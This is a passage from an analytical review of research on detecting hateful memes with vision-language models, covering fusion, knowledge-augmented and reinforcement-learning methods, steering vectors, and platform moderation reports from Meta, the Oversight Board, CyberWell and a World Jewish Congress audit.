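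The best score is less certain because Koushik and colleagues report conflicting results. With a smaller version of CLIP, the same system scored 76.4%, a difference of 43 memes in 1,000. But in their significance test, only the larger version was right on 93 memes and only the smaller was right on 90, a difference of three, so the two results can't both describe the same runs. They also didn't test the system without the captions or without the network that selects them, so it's unclear how much either contributes to the score.

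One example shows a model interpreting a meme before CLIP receives the picture or the text. In this hateful meme, a line about hunting accompanies a photograph of a Black woman running. InternVL described a cheerful picture about fitness, even when given the list of objects. Gemini connected the line with the picture and mentioned a possible stereotype about Black women, and the system selected that caption. In another meme, which implies violence, the list missed some small guns and TRACE called the meme harmless. Changing how the system combines the inputs could not correct that error, because it comes from misreading the picture.

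### Newer fusion methods and a negative result

Researchers have continued to improve fusion on top of CLIP. *DARC-CLIP* (Jin, 2026) lets the picture and text vectors adjust each other several times through attention. On PrideMM, a set of memes about the LGBTQ+ Pride movement, this exchange raised CLIP's AUROC from 0.793 to 0.853. Another component, which adapts the combined features, raised it to 0.878, and the complete system reached 0.886. The gain from fusion is larger than Hate-CLIPper's. According to Jin, the system still struggles with niche cultural symbols and with distinguishing the people in a picture from the people the meme attacks.

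Jin also reports an AUROC of 0.925 on memes about the war in Ukraine as evidence that the system generalises to new subjects. But a text-only BERT scored 0.813 on those memes, higher than its 0.758 on PrideMM. That would be surprising if BERT had been trained only on PrideMM, so Jin may have retrained all the models on the war memes.

Another approach is to measure *incongruity*, the mismatch between picture and text that the skunk joke depends on. *SZED at ArGuard Shared Tasks* (2026) describes an entry in a competition on hateful Arabic memes. It added a mismatch score, based on the cosine similarity between CLIP's picture and text vectors, to a classifier that links image patches with words. The classifier's macro-F1 on the development set was 0.688, which was 0.046 lower than that of a simpler combination of models. The average mismatch score was 0.236 for hateful memes and 0.238 for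 harmless ones. Harmless jokes also rely on mismatch, so the amount of mismatch doesn't show whether a meme attacks anyone. The team cautions that its classification scores varied between training runs, but this doesn't affect the mismatch averages.

### The best scores so far

The table lists published results for the main methods on Hateful Memes. The ISSUES results are from the 2,000-meme test set, and the others are from the 1,000-meme set. A dash marks an unreported figure.

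| Method | Year | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT | 2020 | 0.754 | 69.5% |
| CLIP vectors placed end to end | 2022 | 0.838 | – |
| Hate-CLIPper, as rerun by Mei and colleagues | 2022 | 0.855 | 76.0% |
| ISSUES | 2023 | 0.855 | 77.7% |
| Retrieval-guided contrastive learning | 2023 | 0.870 | 78.8% |
| The same idea with Qwen2-VL-7B | 2025 | 0.911 | 82.1% |
| TRACE | 2026 | – | 80.7% |
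| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on background knowledge and labels | 2026 | – | 83.5% |

The system by Xu and colleagues has the best accuracy, and it did not change how the model combines image and text. The Qwen model from 2025 has the best AUROC. In *ExPO-HM*, Mei, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a model to explain a meme before labelling it, and Xu and colleagues list its macro-F1 as 0.811.

On this dataset, changes to only the fusion step or the contrastive examples, with the same CLIP features, each raised AUROC by 0.01 to 0.02. Moving from VisualBERT to CLIP raised it by about 0.08. If the main fault were in how models combine image and text, one would expect the first kind of change to help more.

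None of these methods seems to have been tested separately on figurative hateful memes. The 24 confounders come closest, but a confounder can differ from its hateful original in a plain fact as easily as in a metaphor. Zheng and colleagues could have run such a test, because every meme in MET-Meme is labelled for both metaphor and offensiveness. Comparing accuracy on offensive memes with and without a metaphor would show whether object detection helps with those that a literal reading misses. FBHM, the harder test by Bhaskar and colleagues, would allow a similar comparison.

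## Adding background knowledge, reasoning and steering

The methods in the last section mostly changed how a model combines a picture with words. Other researchers have kept the model's design and tried adding background facts, practice at reasoning, or adjustments to its internal activations. Each remedy also tests an explanation of why the model failed. If a model improves after learning the relevant facts, it probably lacked them. If it improves through practice on memes that need no special facts, it probably had the ability but rarely used it. If it improves while its weights stay frozen, it must already have had much of the necessary information.

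In practice these inferences are weaker, because all the remedies use labelled memes. A model also learns from the labels what counts as hateful in a particular dataset, and that alone can raise its score.

### Captions, questions and debates

The simplest way to give a classifier more information about a meme is to write that information as text. Plain captions raised scores for Blaier and colleagues but slightly lowered them for Aggarwal and colleagues. Pro-Cap, a system from 2023, instead uses a frozen vision-language model to answer specific questions about the picture, such as who is in it. A text classifier then takes the answers and the meme's own words as input.

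Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, trained Pro-Cap on each of four datasets in turn and tested it on all four. When the training and test memes came from the same dataset, its macro-F1 was 0.61 on Hateful Memes and between 0.81 and 0.90 on the other three. On datasets it had not trained on, it averaged between 0.41 and 0.55, about what random guessing would get, so what the classifier had learned to do with the answers did not carry over to other datasets.

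Asking questions also can't elicit a fact that the answering model lacks. Without the information that the teapot was a badge, the model's answers would mention only a teapot.

Other systems collect several opinions on a meme. ExplainHM has language models debate whether the meme is harmful and passes their arguments to a small classifier, while M2KE gathers explanations from several AI agents. Xu and colleagues list the two systems' accuracy on Hateful Memes as 75.6% and 75.8%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached 75.6% after ordinary fine-tuning on labels, without any debate. The comparison is rough because both systems use an older model, LLaVA-1.5, but it provides no evidence that extra opinions add anything beyond what labels supply.

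### Teaching background knowledge

ProKDA, by Xu and colleagues, has the best accuracy on Hateful Memes, 83.5%. It copies how human annotators train, first studying the background, then labeling memes, and then going back over the difficult ones.

GPT-4o receives each training meme with its correct label and the group it attacks, and writes one or two search phrases that a program uses to retrieve background from Wikipedia. GPT-4o then explains what the words convey, what the picture conveys and how the two work together. For the skunk meme, the search might return an article about the animal's spray. The explanation of how the words and picture work together would be that the compliment is insincere and that "you" takes the place of the animal. This explanation is an interpretation rather than a background fact, and GPT-4o writes it after receiving the correct label and target group.

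Qwen2.5-VL trains on this material in three stages. It first learns to produce the label, the target and the background when shown a meme. Next it learns to answer only "yes" or "no". The program then runs the model on its own training memes and calculates how confident it is about each:

γ = max(p(yes), p(no))

Confidence, γ, is 0.5 when the model is undecided and 1 when it is certain. In the last stage, the 7-billion-parameter model trains only on memes with γ below 0.6, so it would train on a meme with p(yes) = 0.55 but not on one with p(yes) = 0.90.

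This stage uses direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. Here the pair is the correct label and the wrong one. The loss can be written as

L = −log σ(β × Δ)

Δ measures how much the log-odds of the correct label over the wrong one have risen since the stage began. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. Training lowers L by making Δ larger, which moves the undecided memes to the correct side.

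Xu and colleagues tested combinations of the stages on the 1,000 test memes of Hateful Memes. The table gives accuracy.

| Training | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.1% | 63.4% |
| Background only | 68.5% | 74.7% |
| Labels only | 72.2% | 75.6% |
| Background, then labels | 76.5% | 81.9% |
| Labels, then uncertain memes | 76.2% | 80.4% |
| All three stages | 80.2% | 83.5% |

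Labels and a second pass over the uncertain memes raised the larger model's score from 63.4% to 80.4% without any background knowledge. The background stage added another 3.1 points, or 31 memes. Missing knowledge therefore seems to explain only a small part of the errors on this dataset. That may not hold for other datasets, since this one probably contains few coded memes.

Even the 3.1-point gain can't be credited to facts alone. Xu and colleagues didn't train a version without the Wikipedia material, so the gain may come from the worked interpretations. For 100 hateful memes, they compared their Wikipedia-based explanations with ones that GPT-4o wrote from the meme and its label without searching. Language models and two human judges clearly preferred the Wikipedia-based explanations, but that doesn't show that training on them makes a better detector. GPT-4o had also written the Wikipedia-based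 explanations in answer to more structured questions, which may partly explain the preference.

The trained model doesn't look anything up when it labels a new meme, so background from training can help only if it applies to other memes too, as knowledge of a historical atrocity or a common stereotype might. Background on a group's new symbol would still be missing.

Training also improved the model's explanations. Three students rated them from 1 to 5 against human explanations of why each meme was hateful. The average soundness score rose from 2.14 to 3.51 after the background stage and to 3.67 after all three stages. Part of this gain reflects better detection, because an explanation of why a hateful meme is harmless will score badly however well it describes the picture.

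On some memes, every version of the model failed. One shows people with intellectual disabilities making soup, and the name of an ingredient is also an insult. The insult is common slang, so an encyclopedia article would probably not have helped. According to Xu and colleagues, the model did not recognize the disability in the picture, so nothing prompted it to consider the word's second meaning.

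### Why learning to explain can hurt detection

Training a model on an explanation and a label together often makes it worse at detection than training on labels alone. Xu and colleagues and Saha and colleagues each fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on labels alone and, separately, on an explanation followed by the label. The table gives macro-F1 scores. The first three rows are from the ProKDA experiments and the other four are from Saha and colleagues, whose own dataset is called MuPHI.

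| Dataset | Labels only | Explanation, then label |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| MAMI | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| PrideMM | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| MuPHI | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Hateful Memes | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Harmful Covid-19 memes | 0.74 | 0.38 |
| Harmful political memes | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The label comes last and is very short, which may explain much of this. Fine-tuning minimises

L = −Σₜ log P(word t | meme, correct words before t)

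The explanations for MuPHI average about 115 words, so the label contributes less than 1% of the terms in this sum. The label is also the easiest term to predict, because during training it follows a correct explanation that another model wrote knowing the answer. After an explanation that the line compares the reader to a skunk, a model can predict "hateful" without having understood the picture. With a new meme, the model has to write the explanation itself, and the label then follows from whatever it wrote.

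Saha and colleagues give the example of a meme that shows a printer producing $100 bills under the words "look like a million bucks", a hint at counterfeiting. The model trained on explanations had learned what an explanation looks like, but not how to find the connection between the image and the text. It described the printer and the phrase correctly, but took the meme as encouragement to succeed financially and called it harmless.

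Xu and colleagues call this interference between the two tasks, and ProKDA avoids it by training on one task at a time. But explaining first doesn't always hurt. ExPO-HM also explains before it labels, and it did well on Hateful Memes. Its supervised training was followed by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and becomes more likely to give the rewarded ones. This can reward the label directly, so a fluent explanation that leads to the wrong label no longer counts as a success.

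### Training on metaphors

Two teams trained models on figurative meaning without asking them to detect hate. In *MetaGPT*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), from the same group as ProKDA, built MUnd, a dataset of about 32,000 questions and answers on memes from MET-Meme and MEMECAP. The questions ask whether a meme contains a metaphor, which two things the metaphor connects, and what the meme means. One meme presents an electric iron as a luxury yacht, so the correct pair is "electric iron, yacht". GPT-4o drafted fuller interpretations from the existing annotations. One researcher corrected them and three more had to agree, which they did for 94% of the interpretations.

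MetaGPT is LLaVA-1.5-7B fine-tuned on these questions. Because the words printed on a meme cover parts of the picture, it also has a module that erases them, fills in the background and cuts the cleaned picture into quarters. The module then adds compressed features of the cleaned picture and its quarters to those of the original meme.

MetaGPT had a weighted F1 of 0.87 at telling metaphorical from literal memes. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the two classes in proportion to their size. The best of the eight other models, MiniCPM-V 2.6, had 0.69, and LLaVA-1.5 without the training had 0.17.

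Another model, CogVLM, has exactly the precision, recall and F1 that a model would get by giving the same answer every time, if that answer were right for 27.9% of the memes. Always giving the opposite answer would have produced an F1 of 0.60. If the smaller class is the metaphorical one, as seems likely, CogVLM labelled every meme metaphorical, an extreme form of the bias that Zhou and colleagues reported. Much of what LLaVA learned from training may have been to avoid a similar bias. MetaGPT's 0.87 is still well above the score for either constant answer.

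Naming the two things a metaphor connects is a better test of understanding. Human judges accepted 48% of MetaGPT's pairs, and it found 42% of the correct ones. No other model had an F1 above 0.05. Some may have failed because the format was unfamiliar, but MetaGPT was trained on this exact format and still missed most of the correct pairs.

*MetaphorStar* (Zhang, Niu and Li, 2026) used reinforcement learning alone. Its images come from II-Bench, a benchmark of 1,434 images with implied meanings, including comics, posters, paintings and some memes. GPT-4.1 wrote 14,099 true-or-false statements about them, some on what an image shows and others on what it implies. The main models were trained on 984 statements about 100 images.

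The model describes the image, considers what it implies, and then answers. The reward for a written attempt τ is

R(τ) = α × R_acc(τ) + (1 − α) × R_format(τ)

R_acc depends on whether the answer is right, R_format penalises attempts that don't follow the required layout, and α is 0.5. The model makes five attempts at each statement, and training compares each attempt's reward r with the rest of its group:

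Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose all five attempts follow the layout and three are right. A right answer earns 0.5 more reward than a wrong one, so the three right answers get A = 0.82 and the two wrong ones get −1.22. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all five are right or all five are wrong, the model learns nothing because the rewards are equal. The method can therefore strengthen only what the model already does some of the time, which is why a gain suggests unused ability. This argument is weaker for true-or-false statements, because a model that guesses is still right, and rewarded, half the time.

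Zhang and colleagues tested the models on 50 images with true-or-false statements and on another 50 images with multiple-choice and open questions. GPT-4o graded the open answers.

| Model | True or false | Multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28% | 46% | 2.34 |
| With supervised training only | 42% | 28% | 3.34 |
| With supervised training, then reinforcement learning | 56% | 28% | 3.66 |
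| With reinforcement learning only (MetaphorStar-7B) | 70% | 74% | 3.22 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 56% | 62% | 3.08 |
| MetaphorStar-32B | 74% | 78% | 3.94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58% | 76% | 3.82 |

The true-or-false scores probably count the images for which a model judged every statement correctly. That would explain how a model can score 28% when guessing gets half the statements right, and why every score in the column is a multiple of 2%, since there are 50 images. Zhang and colleagues don't state the scoring rule. With about ten statements per image and independent errors, Gemini's 58% would correspond to judging roughly 95% of individual statements correctly, and MetaphorStar-32B's 74% to about 97%. MetaphorStar-32B got 37 images right and Gemini 29, a lead not much larger than chance could produce with 50 images. On multiple choice, MetaphorStar-32B leads by one image.

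The improvement over the original Qwen models is much larger and also appears in question formats the models weren't trained on. That supports the idea that they had an ability they weren't using. But only five of the 50 true-or-false test images are memes, and the benchmark isn't about hate, so the scores don't show whether this training would help a model recognise a hateful metaphor.

The supervised training, which many teams use as a warm-up, had the model imitate 984 chains of reasoning written by Claude 3.7. It cut multiple-choice accuracy from 46% to 28%, and reinforcement learning afterwards did not restore it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety. Entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probabilities over many possible next words, fell from 1.33 in the original model to 0.30 after imitation. When a model nearly always writes the same thing, reinforcement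 learning has almost nothing to compare, as the formula for A shows.

The results on the open questions seem to contradict this, because the models with supervised training scored highest among the 7-billion-parameter versions. According to Zhang and colleagues, the grader scored long answers as if they were deep. If so, MetaphorStar-32B's narrow lead over Gemini on the open questions isn't strong evidence either.

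### Practice at reasoning about hidden harm

Saha and colleagues designed MuPHI to test reasoning without testing cultural knowledge. It has 659 harmful and 971 harmless memes. The harmful ones cover hate speech, violence, fraud and pornography, and in each of them the picture and the words are each innocent on their own. They generated the pictures with an image model, printed text on them, and dropped memes whose meaning was ambiguous or depended on a particular culture. They made the harmless versions by printing different words on the same picture.

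On a test set of 48 harmful and 48 harmless memes, six open models had macro-F1 scores between 0.46 and 0.67, while GPT-5.5 had 0.81. If missing facts were the main problem, models should do well on this set. The open models improved by 17.5 points on average when Saha and colleagues told the models to describe the picture and the words separately before judging.

They take this as a sign that the models understand each half but fail to connect the two. The error rates also fit a simpler explanation. The open models leaned towards "harmful", and describing the meme first may have made them more cautious. Without that instruction, they caught 88% to 98% of the harmful memes but correctly cleared only 15% to 48% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.5 had no such lean, and the same instruction lowered its score to 0.78, turning five correct answers into errors, all on harmful memes.

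The models' explanations are better evidence that they fail to connect a meme's picture with its words. GPT-5.4-mini compared these explanations with ones that people had corrected. At least 87.5% of each open model's explanations described the picture and the words adequately, but when the models answered without special instructions, only 52% to 76% identified why the combination was harmful or harmless. This is close to the failure that the 2024 claim describes, and missing cultural knowledge is unlikely to explain it on these memes.

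The team also measured how often a model labelled both memes of a matched pair correctly, which random guessing would do 25% of the time. The best result among the open models was 35% on 457 MuPHI pairs and 25% on 1,050 pairs from Hateful Memes.

To improve this, the team first fine-tuned models on labels alone and then used reinforcement learning, with a method they call CHIL. The model writes down what it sees, what the combination implies, and a verdict. The reward is

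R = R_out + λ × c × R_res

R_out is +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. R_res is a score between 0 and 1 for the reasoning, given by a small language model that never sees the picture or the correct label. The model checks whether the reasoning connects a particular visual detail with particular words, relies on evidence it has stated, and reaches a verdict that follows. λ is 0.4, and c is 1 after a correct verdict and 0.25 after a wrong one. A correct verdict therefore gets between 1.0 and 1.4, and a wrong one gets between −1.0 and −0.9, however good the reasoning is.

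What Qwen2.5-VL learned from reinforcement learning on MuPHI carried over to Hateful Memes to some extent. Its macro-F1 there rose from 0.585 after training on MuPHI labels to 0.642 after reinforcement learning on the same MuPHI memes. The reinforcement learning involved no facts about the Hateful Memes test, so the gain fits the idea that the model had an ability it wasn't using. The gain is modest, since GPT-5.5 scored 0.72 on Hateful Memes with no training.

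Across three models and three training sets, the method raised the 27 scores on unseen datasets by 2.5 points on average. When the models were trained on Hateful Memes, seven of the nine scores on unseen datasets fell, even though scores on Hateful Memes itself rose by 8.9 points. Saha and colleagues suspect that inconsistent labels in Hateful Memes are the cause. The models may instead have learned peculiarities of that dataset, such as harmless versions of memes whose text describes the picture.

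The gains on unseen datasets don't seem to come from the reward for good reasoning. Saha and colleagues also trained models with the verdict reward alone, and adding the reasoning reward changed the average score on those datasets by −1.1, +0.1 and −1.5 points for the three models, which is within the variation between training runs. The reasoning reward did improve the explanations, mostly in saying why a combination is harmful, which would be useful to a moderator.

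### Steering a model without changing its weights

Bhaskar and colleagues added one steering vector to the activations at each layer of the model:

h′ₗ = hₗ + c × αₗ × vₗ

Here hₗ is the activation at layer l, vₗ is the vector for that layer, αₗ is a learned strength, and c is a single multiplier that the researchers set afterwards. The method learns about 131,000 numbers, compared with 29 million for the fine-tuning method they also tried. The vectors are the same for every meme, so they can't supply a missing fact about a particular picture and can only change how the model uses what it has extracted.

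The team learned the vectors from the 500 FBHM memes they had set aside, which are ten versions each of 50 base memes. For every meme, they first gave the unsteered model 32 labelled examples and recorded its probabilities for the first word of the answer. The steered model saw only the meme. Its loss was

L = D(P_examples, P_steered) − 0.5 × log P_steered(correct label)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the steered model's probabilities are from those it is meant to copy. The second term pushes the model towards the correct label.

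Bhaskar and colleagues describe this as transferring the reasoning prompted by the examples into the vectors, but putting 32 examples in the prompt raised Qwen3-VL-8B's macro-F1 on FBHM only from 0.46 to 0.49. Steering raised it to 0.73, so most of the improvement must come from the term with the correct labels.

With steering, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 76.1%, above the 66.7% the model would get by always answering "hateful". The accuracy and macro-F1 imply that the steered model flagged about 83% of the hateful memes, up from 71%, and about 38% of the harmless ones, down from 78%. If steering had only made the model more or less likely to say "hateful", both rates would have moved in the same direction. The model must already have extracted information that separates hateful memes from harmless ones, but its unsteered answers used that information poorly.

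The gain varied between models. Steering brought Pixtral-12B to a macro-F1 of 0.58, but its accuracy of 63.2% was still below that of always answering "hateful". Fine-tuning on the same 500 memes left Qwen at 0.47, almost where it started. The training seems to have barely changed the model, so this result is probably not a fair measure of what fine-tuning can do.

It is less certain what the vectors picked out, because the training and test memes share a design. No base meme appears in both sets, but the same four researchers made all of them, using the same 25 rhetorical devices and ten target groups. A meme's device also largely predicts its label. One family of devices contains only harmless memes, such as counter-speech, while the family for composition and visual metaphor seems to contain only hateful ones. With 50 base memes for 25 devices, the model saw about two examples of each.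 It could have learned which devices are labeled harmless in FBHM without understanding any single meme better.

The results on other datasets fit this explanation. The vectors that raised Qwen's macro-F1 by 27 points on FBHM raised it by 1.5 points on Hateful Memes and lowered it by about one point on MAMI. A smaller concern is that the team chose the multiplier c for FBHM using the same 500 memes it had used to train the vectors, but the best value on the test set would have added only about one point.

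The improvement from steering is hard to interpret, as the results on metaphor show. In the Qwen model that had also been trained on Hateful Memes, steering raised accuracy on the composition and metaphor family from 53% to 92%. If every meme in that family is hateful, always answering "hateful" would score 100%. Bhaskar and colleagues still list hate expressed through structural metaphor among the failures that steering doesn't fix. Of 50 sampled hateful memes that the steered model missed, 14 used technical diagrams as metaphors.

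The reported experiments split the memes only by base meme, so every device could appear in both the steering and test sets. Leaving some devices out of the 500 steering memes and testing on memes that use them would show whether the vectors also help with new devices.

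## Reports from platforms that moderate memes

Most of the tests so far used memes that researchers collected, rewrote or generated, each with one agreed label. Platforms have to handle whatever people post, in far larger numbers, and some users try to evade moderation. Reports by platforms and the groups that monitor them can show which posts cause problems in practice and what happens when users complain.

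Platform reports contain little information about why a model fails. Outsiders usually see only that a hateful meme is still online, which could be because a model misread it, the company's rules allow it, a user report closed before anyone looked at it, or a human reviewer chose to leave it up.

### A cartoon meme that survived six reports

The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions on Facebook and Instagram, documented one such meme in detail in its decision *Holocaust Denial* (23 January 2024). The meme, posted on Instagram on 8 September 2020, shows a character from a children's cartoon presenting "fun facts" that dispute the number of Holocaust victims and the existence of crematoria at Auschwitz.

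Users reported the post six times for hate speech, and Meta left it up each time. On 12 October 2020, between the fourth report and the fifth, Meta explicitly banned Holocaust denial.

| Rules at the time | Handled automatically | Reviewed by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Before the explicit ban | Three reports | One report (7 October 2020) |
| After the explicit ban | One report and one appeal, both closed without review | One report (25 May 2023) |

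The automatic closures came from a policy that Meta introduced early in the Covid-19 pandemic to shorten the queue for its reviewers, and was still using in May 2023. The Board doesn't say how many of the first three reports software assessed and how many it closed without assessing. Software therefore judged the meme at most three times, all in the five weeks after it appeared and before OpenAI released CLIP, so we can learn almost nothing from the case about how a current vision-language model would do.

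The human reviewers made the clearer mistake. Meta told the Board that its rules did not ban Holocaust denial alone at the time of the first review, though the Board thought the post already broke an older rule against mocking the victims of hate crimes. Meta had banned Holocaust denial more than two years before the second review, and it accepts that the second reviewer was wrong to leave the post up. The reviewer's reasoning is unknown because Meta doesn't require these reviewers to record why they leave a post up. Meta removed the meme only after the Board took the case.

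The denial claims in this meme were in plain English in a speech bubble, so a reviewer needed some knowledge of history but did not have to interpret a metaphor or symbol. The cartoon may have made the post look like a joke. A study the Board commissioned found that people often use children's cartoon characters to get past moderation and reach a younger audience.

The person who posted the meme told the Board that it was a parody of far-right beliefs. The Board rejected this partly because the person had insisted in the comments that the claims were "real history". A model that receives only the image would not have that evidence, however well it could detect irony.

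The commissioned study also found that posts using openly denialist terms had declined markedly since October 2020, while denial persisted in other forms, including memes and cartoons that only imply it. One would expect this if moderation catches words more easily than implied meaning. But the researchers mainly used CrowdTangle, a tool for searching public posts, which shows what remains online, not what Meta took down. Some users may also have stopped using terms they expected Meta to look for.

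When the Board asked how well Meta's systems removed Holocaust denial, Meta had no figures. Its reviewers labelled such posts only as "hate speech", so the company could not measure its error rate on denial, let alone on memes that hint at it.

### Meta's own account of its language models

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use "more advanced AI systems" to enforce its rules and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes these systems as tools built on large language models. Citing the Financial Times, The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that language models had already taken over about half of the requests for human review, and that Meta planned to exceed 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year.

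Meta claims that the new systems can adapt to niche subcultures, changing code words, emoji meanings and slang. If so, they would help with codes that change after training. The early results in the announcement don't test this. They cover scams, impersonation, stolen accounts and sexual solicitation, but not hate speech. On sexual solicitation, the systems found twice as many violations as the review teams and cut mistakes by more than 60%.

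Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* gives one example of the systems picking up nuance, in which a system detected a fake website posing as a sporting goods shop. The site showed a genuine logo alongside unusually low prices and a suspicious web address. Detecting this required combining a picture with text, which is more than matching a word to an object. But anyone who knows how online shops work could spot the fraud, so the example doesn't test knowledge of coded meanings.

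Meta later told the Guardian that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations, according to *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). These figures are relative. If reviewers get 10% of cases wrong, 13% fewer mistakes means an error rate of 8.7%, and if they get 30% wrong, it means about 26%. The figures are also averages, so a large gain on scams could hide a loss on hateful memes.

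According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items that people posted in a quarter. This figure doesn't show how often removals are correct, because it is a share of all posts, most of which were never candidates for removal. Suppose that 1,000 memes in a million are hateful, and that a system removes 900 of them together with 900 harmless ones. The wrongly removed memes are 0.09% of the total but half of the removals.

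Meta trained its moderation models partly on human reviewers' earlier decisions on appeals, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. A model trained this way learns where reviewers draw the line between a joke and an attack, which it could not learn from an encyclopedia, but it can also learn the reviewers' mistakes.

### The Board's consultation and CyberWell's reply

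The Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, responded to Meta's announcement within days in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in neglected languages, but wrote that AI systems "still struggle with the nuances of sarcasm, humor and coded language". They said they knew this from experience but gave no figures.

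On 1 October 2026 the Oversight Board asked for public comments in *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). The Board repeats the warning about sarcasm and codes, and asks how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a model should pass a case to a person, and what research exists on images, video and audio. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system and will draw on it for its report. The report could provide better evidence than anything now public, depending on how much Meta allows the Board to publish.

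CyberWell, a nonprofit that campaigns against online antisemitism, submitted a comment the same month. It is not a neutral observer, since it is a trusted partner of Meta, TikTok and YouTube and reports posts to platform moderators. Its first recommendation is that platforms work with subject-matter experts, and CyberWell (2026) says it is turning its own expertise into datasets and evaluation tools for platforms.

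CyberWell's comment *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) argues that single words or phrases often don't reveal a harmful meaning, and that codes, humour and disclaimers can make an attack look harmless. Its examples differ in what a model would need to understand them. One is an AI-generated video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with text that celebrates the murders and an emoji that stands for Jews because of how its name sounds. A model that recognised the man and the place could find the video hateful without knowing what the emoji means.

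The Jerusalem Post's *CyberWell publishes guidelines to ensure AI safety standards, combat hate* describes another video that calculates how hard it would be to bake six million pizzas in five years. This tests figurative understanding because the viewer has to realise that the pizzas stand for people. In a third example, commenters under a news report about murdered embassy workers praised Hitler without naming him. According to the newspaper, automated filters struggle with such comments because they judge each comment separately from the post.

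CyberWell chose these posts as illustrations, so they can't show how often a language model would fail on such posts. The newspaper says that automated filters often miss such content, but a filter that searches for banned words would miss the pizza video whether or not a vision-language model would understand it. Among other things, CyberWell asks platforms to test their models on dialects, slang, irony and codes, to send difficult cases to people, and to publish error rates. The error rates would help most in answering this report's question, particularly if they separated memes from plain text.

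### Posts removed by mistake

CyberWell's examples are mostly hateful posts that a system might miss, but other reports describe harmless posts that moderators took down. The Forward reported that a user shared an interview with the rapper Ye together with a video of a reporter condemning Ye's remarks and describing a family link to Holocaust victims. Meta's detection system failed to recognise the criticism, and the company removed the post as hate speech. The Board said both human and automated moderators make this mistake too often. The models tested on FBHM also tended to flag counter-speech.

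The newer systems may share the problem. Harrison Dupré reports that Meta employees told the Guardian that AI moderation has trouble with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often removes posts it shouldn't. heise online summarises a Financial Times report in which staff likewise criticised the models for blocking or hiding harmless posts. Meta rejects the description of its moderation as dysfunctional. Both accounts could be true if the errors are concentrated in smaller languages and context-dependent posts, since Meta gave averages while the employees described their impressions.

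Digital rights groups worry about false alarms. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, York and McSherry (2026) recall in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that the group was already calling for highly transparent automated moderation in 2020. ECNL's civil-society report *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* notes that most platforms adapt a few existing language models instead of building their own. A choice made in training one model can then affect what people may post on many platforms. If such a model treats the name of a group as a warning sign, every platform that uses it may wrongly flag posts that mention the group.

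People also disagree about what platforms should remove, and a better understanding of memes would not settle that. In the Holocaust denial case, one public comment argued that Meta should remove denial only when it directly incites violence, and a minority of the Board thought Meta had not shown that removal was the least intrusive remedy.

### How many reported posts disappear

The World Jewish Congress, which represents Jewish communities internationally, tried to count how many antisemitic posts platforms take down. It audited 754 posts that Jewish users in Europe had submitted through a special app between February 2025 and April 2026. The users classified the posts using the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's working definition of antisemitism and noted whether they had also reported them to the platform. In May 2026 the researchers checked which posts were still online.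 The table uses figures from The Jerusalem Post's *Antisemitic social media content often stays online despite users flagging*.

| Platform | Posts | No longer online |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 259 | 13.9% |
| Instagram and X | About 196 each | 12% to 15% |
| TikTok | About 73 | 64.4% |
| All six platforms | 754 | 18.7% |

About 19% of the posts that users had reported were gone, compared with about 18% of those they had not. The World Jewish Congress concludes that reporting made almost no difference. However, these figures combine platforms that behave very differently. On TikTok, 70.6% of reported posts were gone, compared with 64.4% of posts overall, so unreported posts must have disappeared less often and reporting may have helped. About 197 of the reported posts were on Facebook, where few posts of any kind came down.

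The 19% figure also does not measure the share of antisemitic posts that platforms remove. The audit leaves out posts that platforms deleted before a user could find them, which lowers the figure, and counts posts deleted by their own authors as removed, which raises it. Other people may have reported some of the "unreported" posts, and posts from early 2025 had over a year to disappear while the latest had only weeks.

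The breakdown by subject suggests that removal depends on the platforms' rules as well as on detection. Nearly 35% of the posts that incited violence were gone, but all 28 posts that compared Israeli policy to Nazism were still up. If each of those 28 had independently had the average chance of disappearing, the probability that all would remain is about 0.3%. The most likely explanation is that the platforms' rules don't forbid this comparison, even though the audit counts it as antisemitic. If so, a model that understood these posts perfectly would still have left them up. The published figures don't separate memes from other posts.

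### Meta's 2025 rule change and one new account

In January 2025, the month before the audit began, Meta lifted restrictions on contested subjects such as immigration and ended third-party fact-checking, according to Gizmodo's *Meta's Oversight Board Is Worried Meta's New Policies Will Harm Human Rights*. Meta also says that it now focuses its own searches for violations on illegal and severe content, such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs, fraud and scams. A hateful meme that nobody reports may therefore stay online without any model checking it.

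Since the audit has no posts from before the change, it can't show how much the change mattered. X, which Meta's rules don't affect, lost about as few posts as Instagram did, so Meta's policy is unlikely to be the only reason for the low rates.

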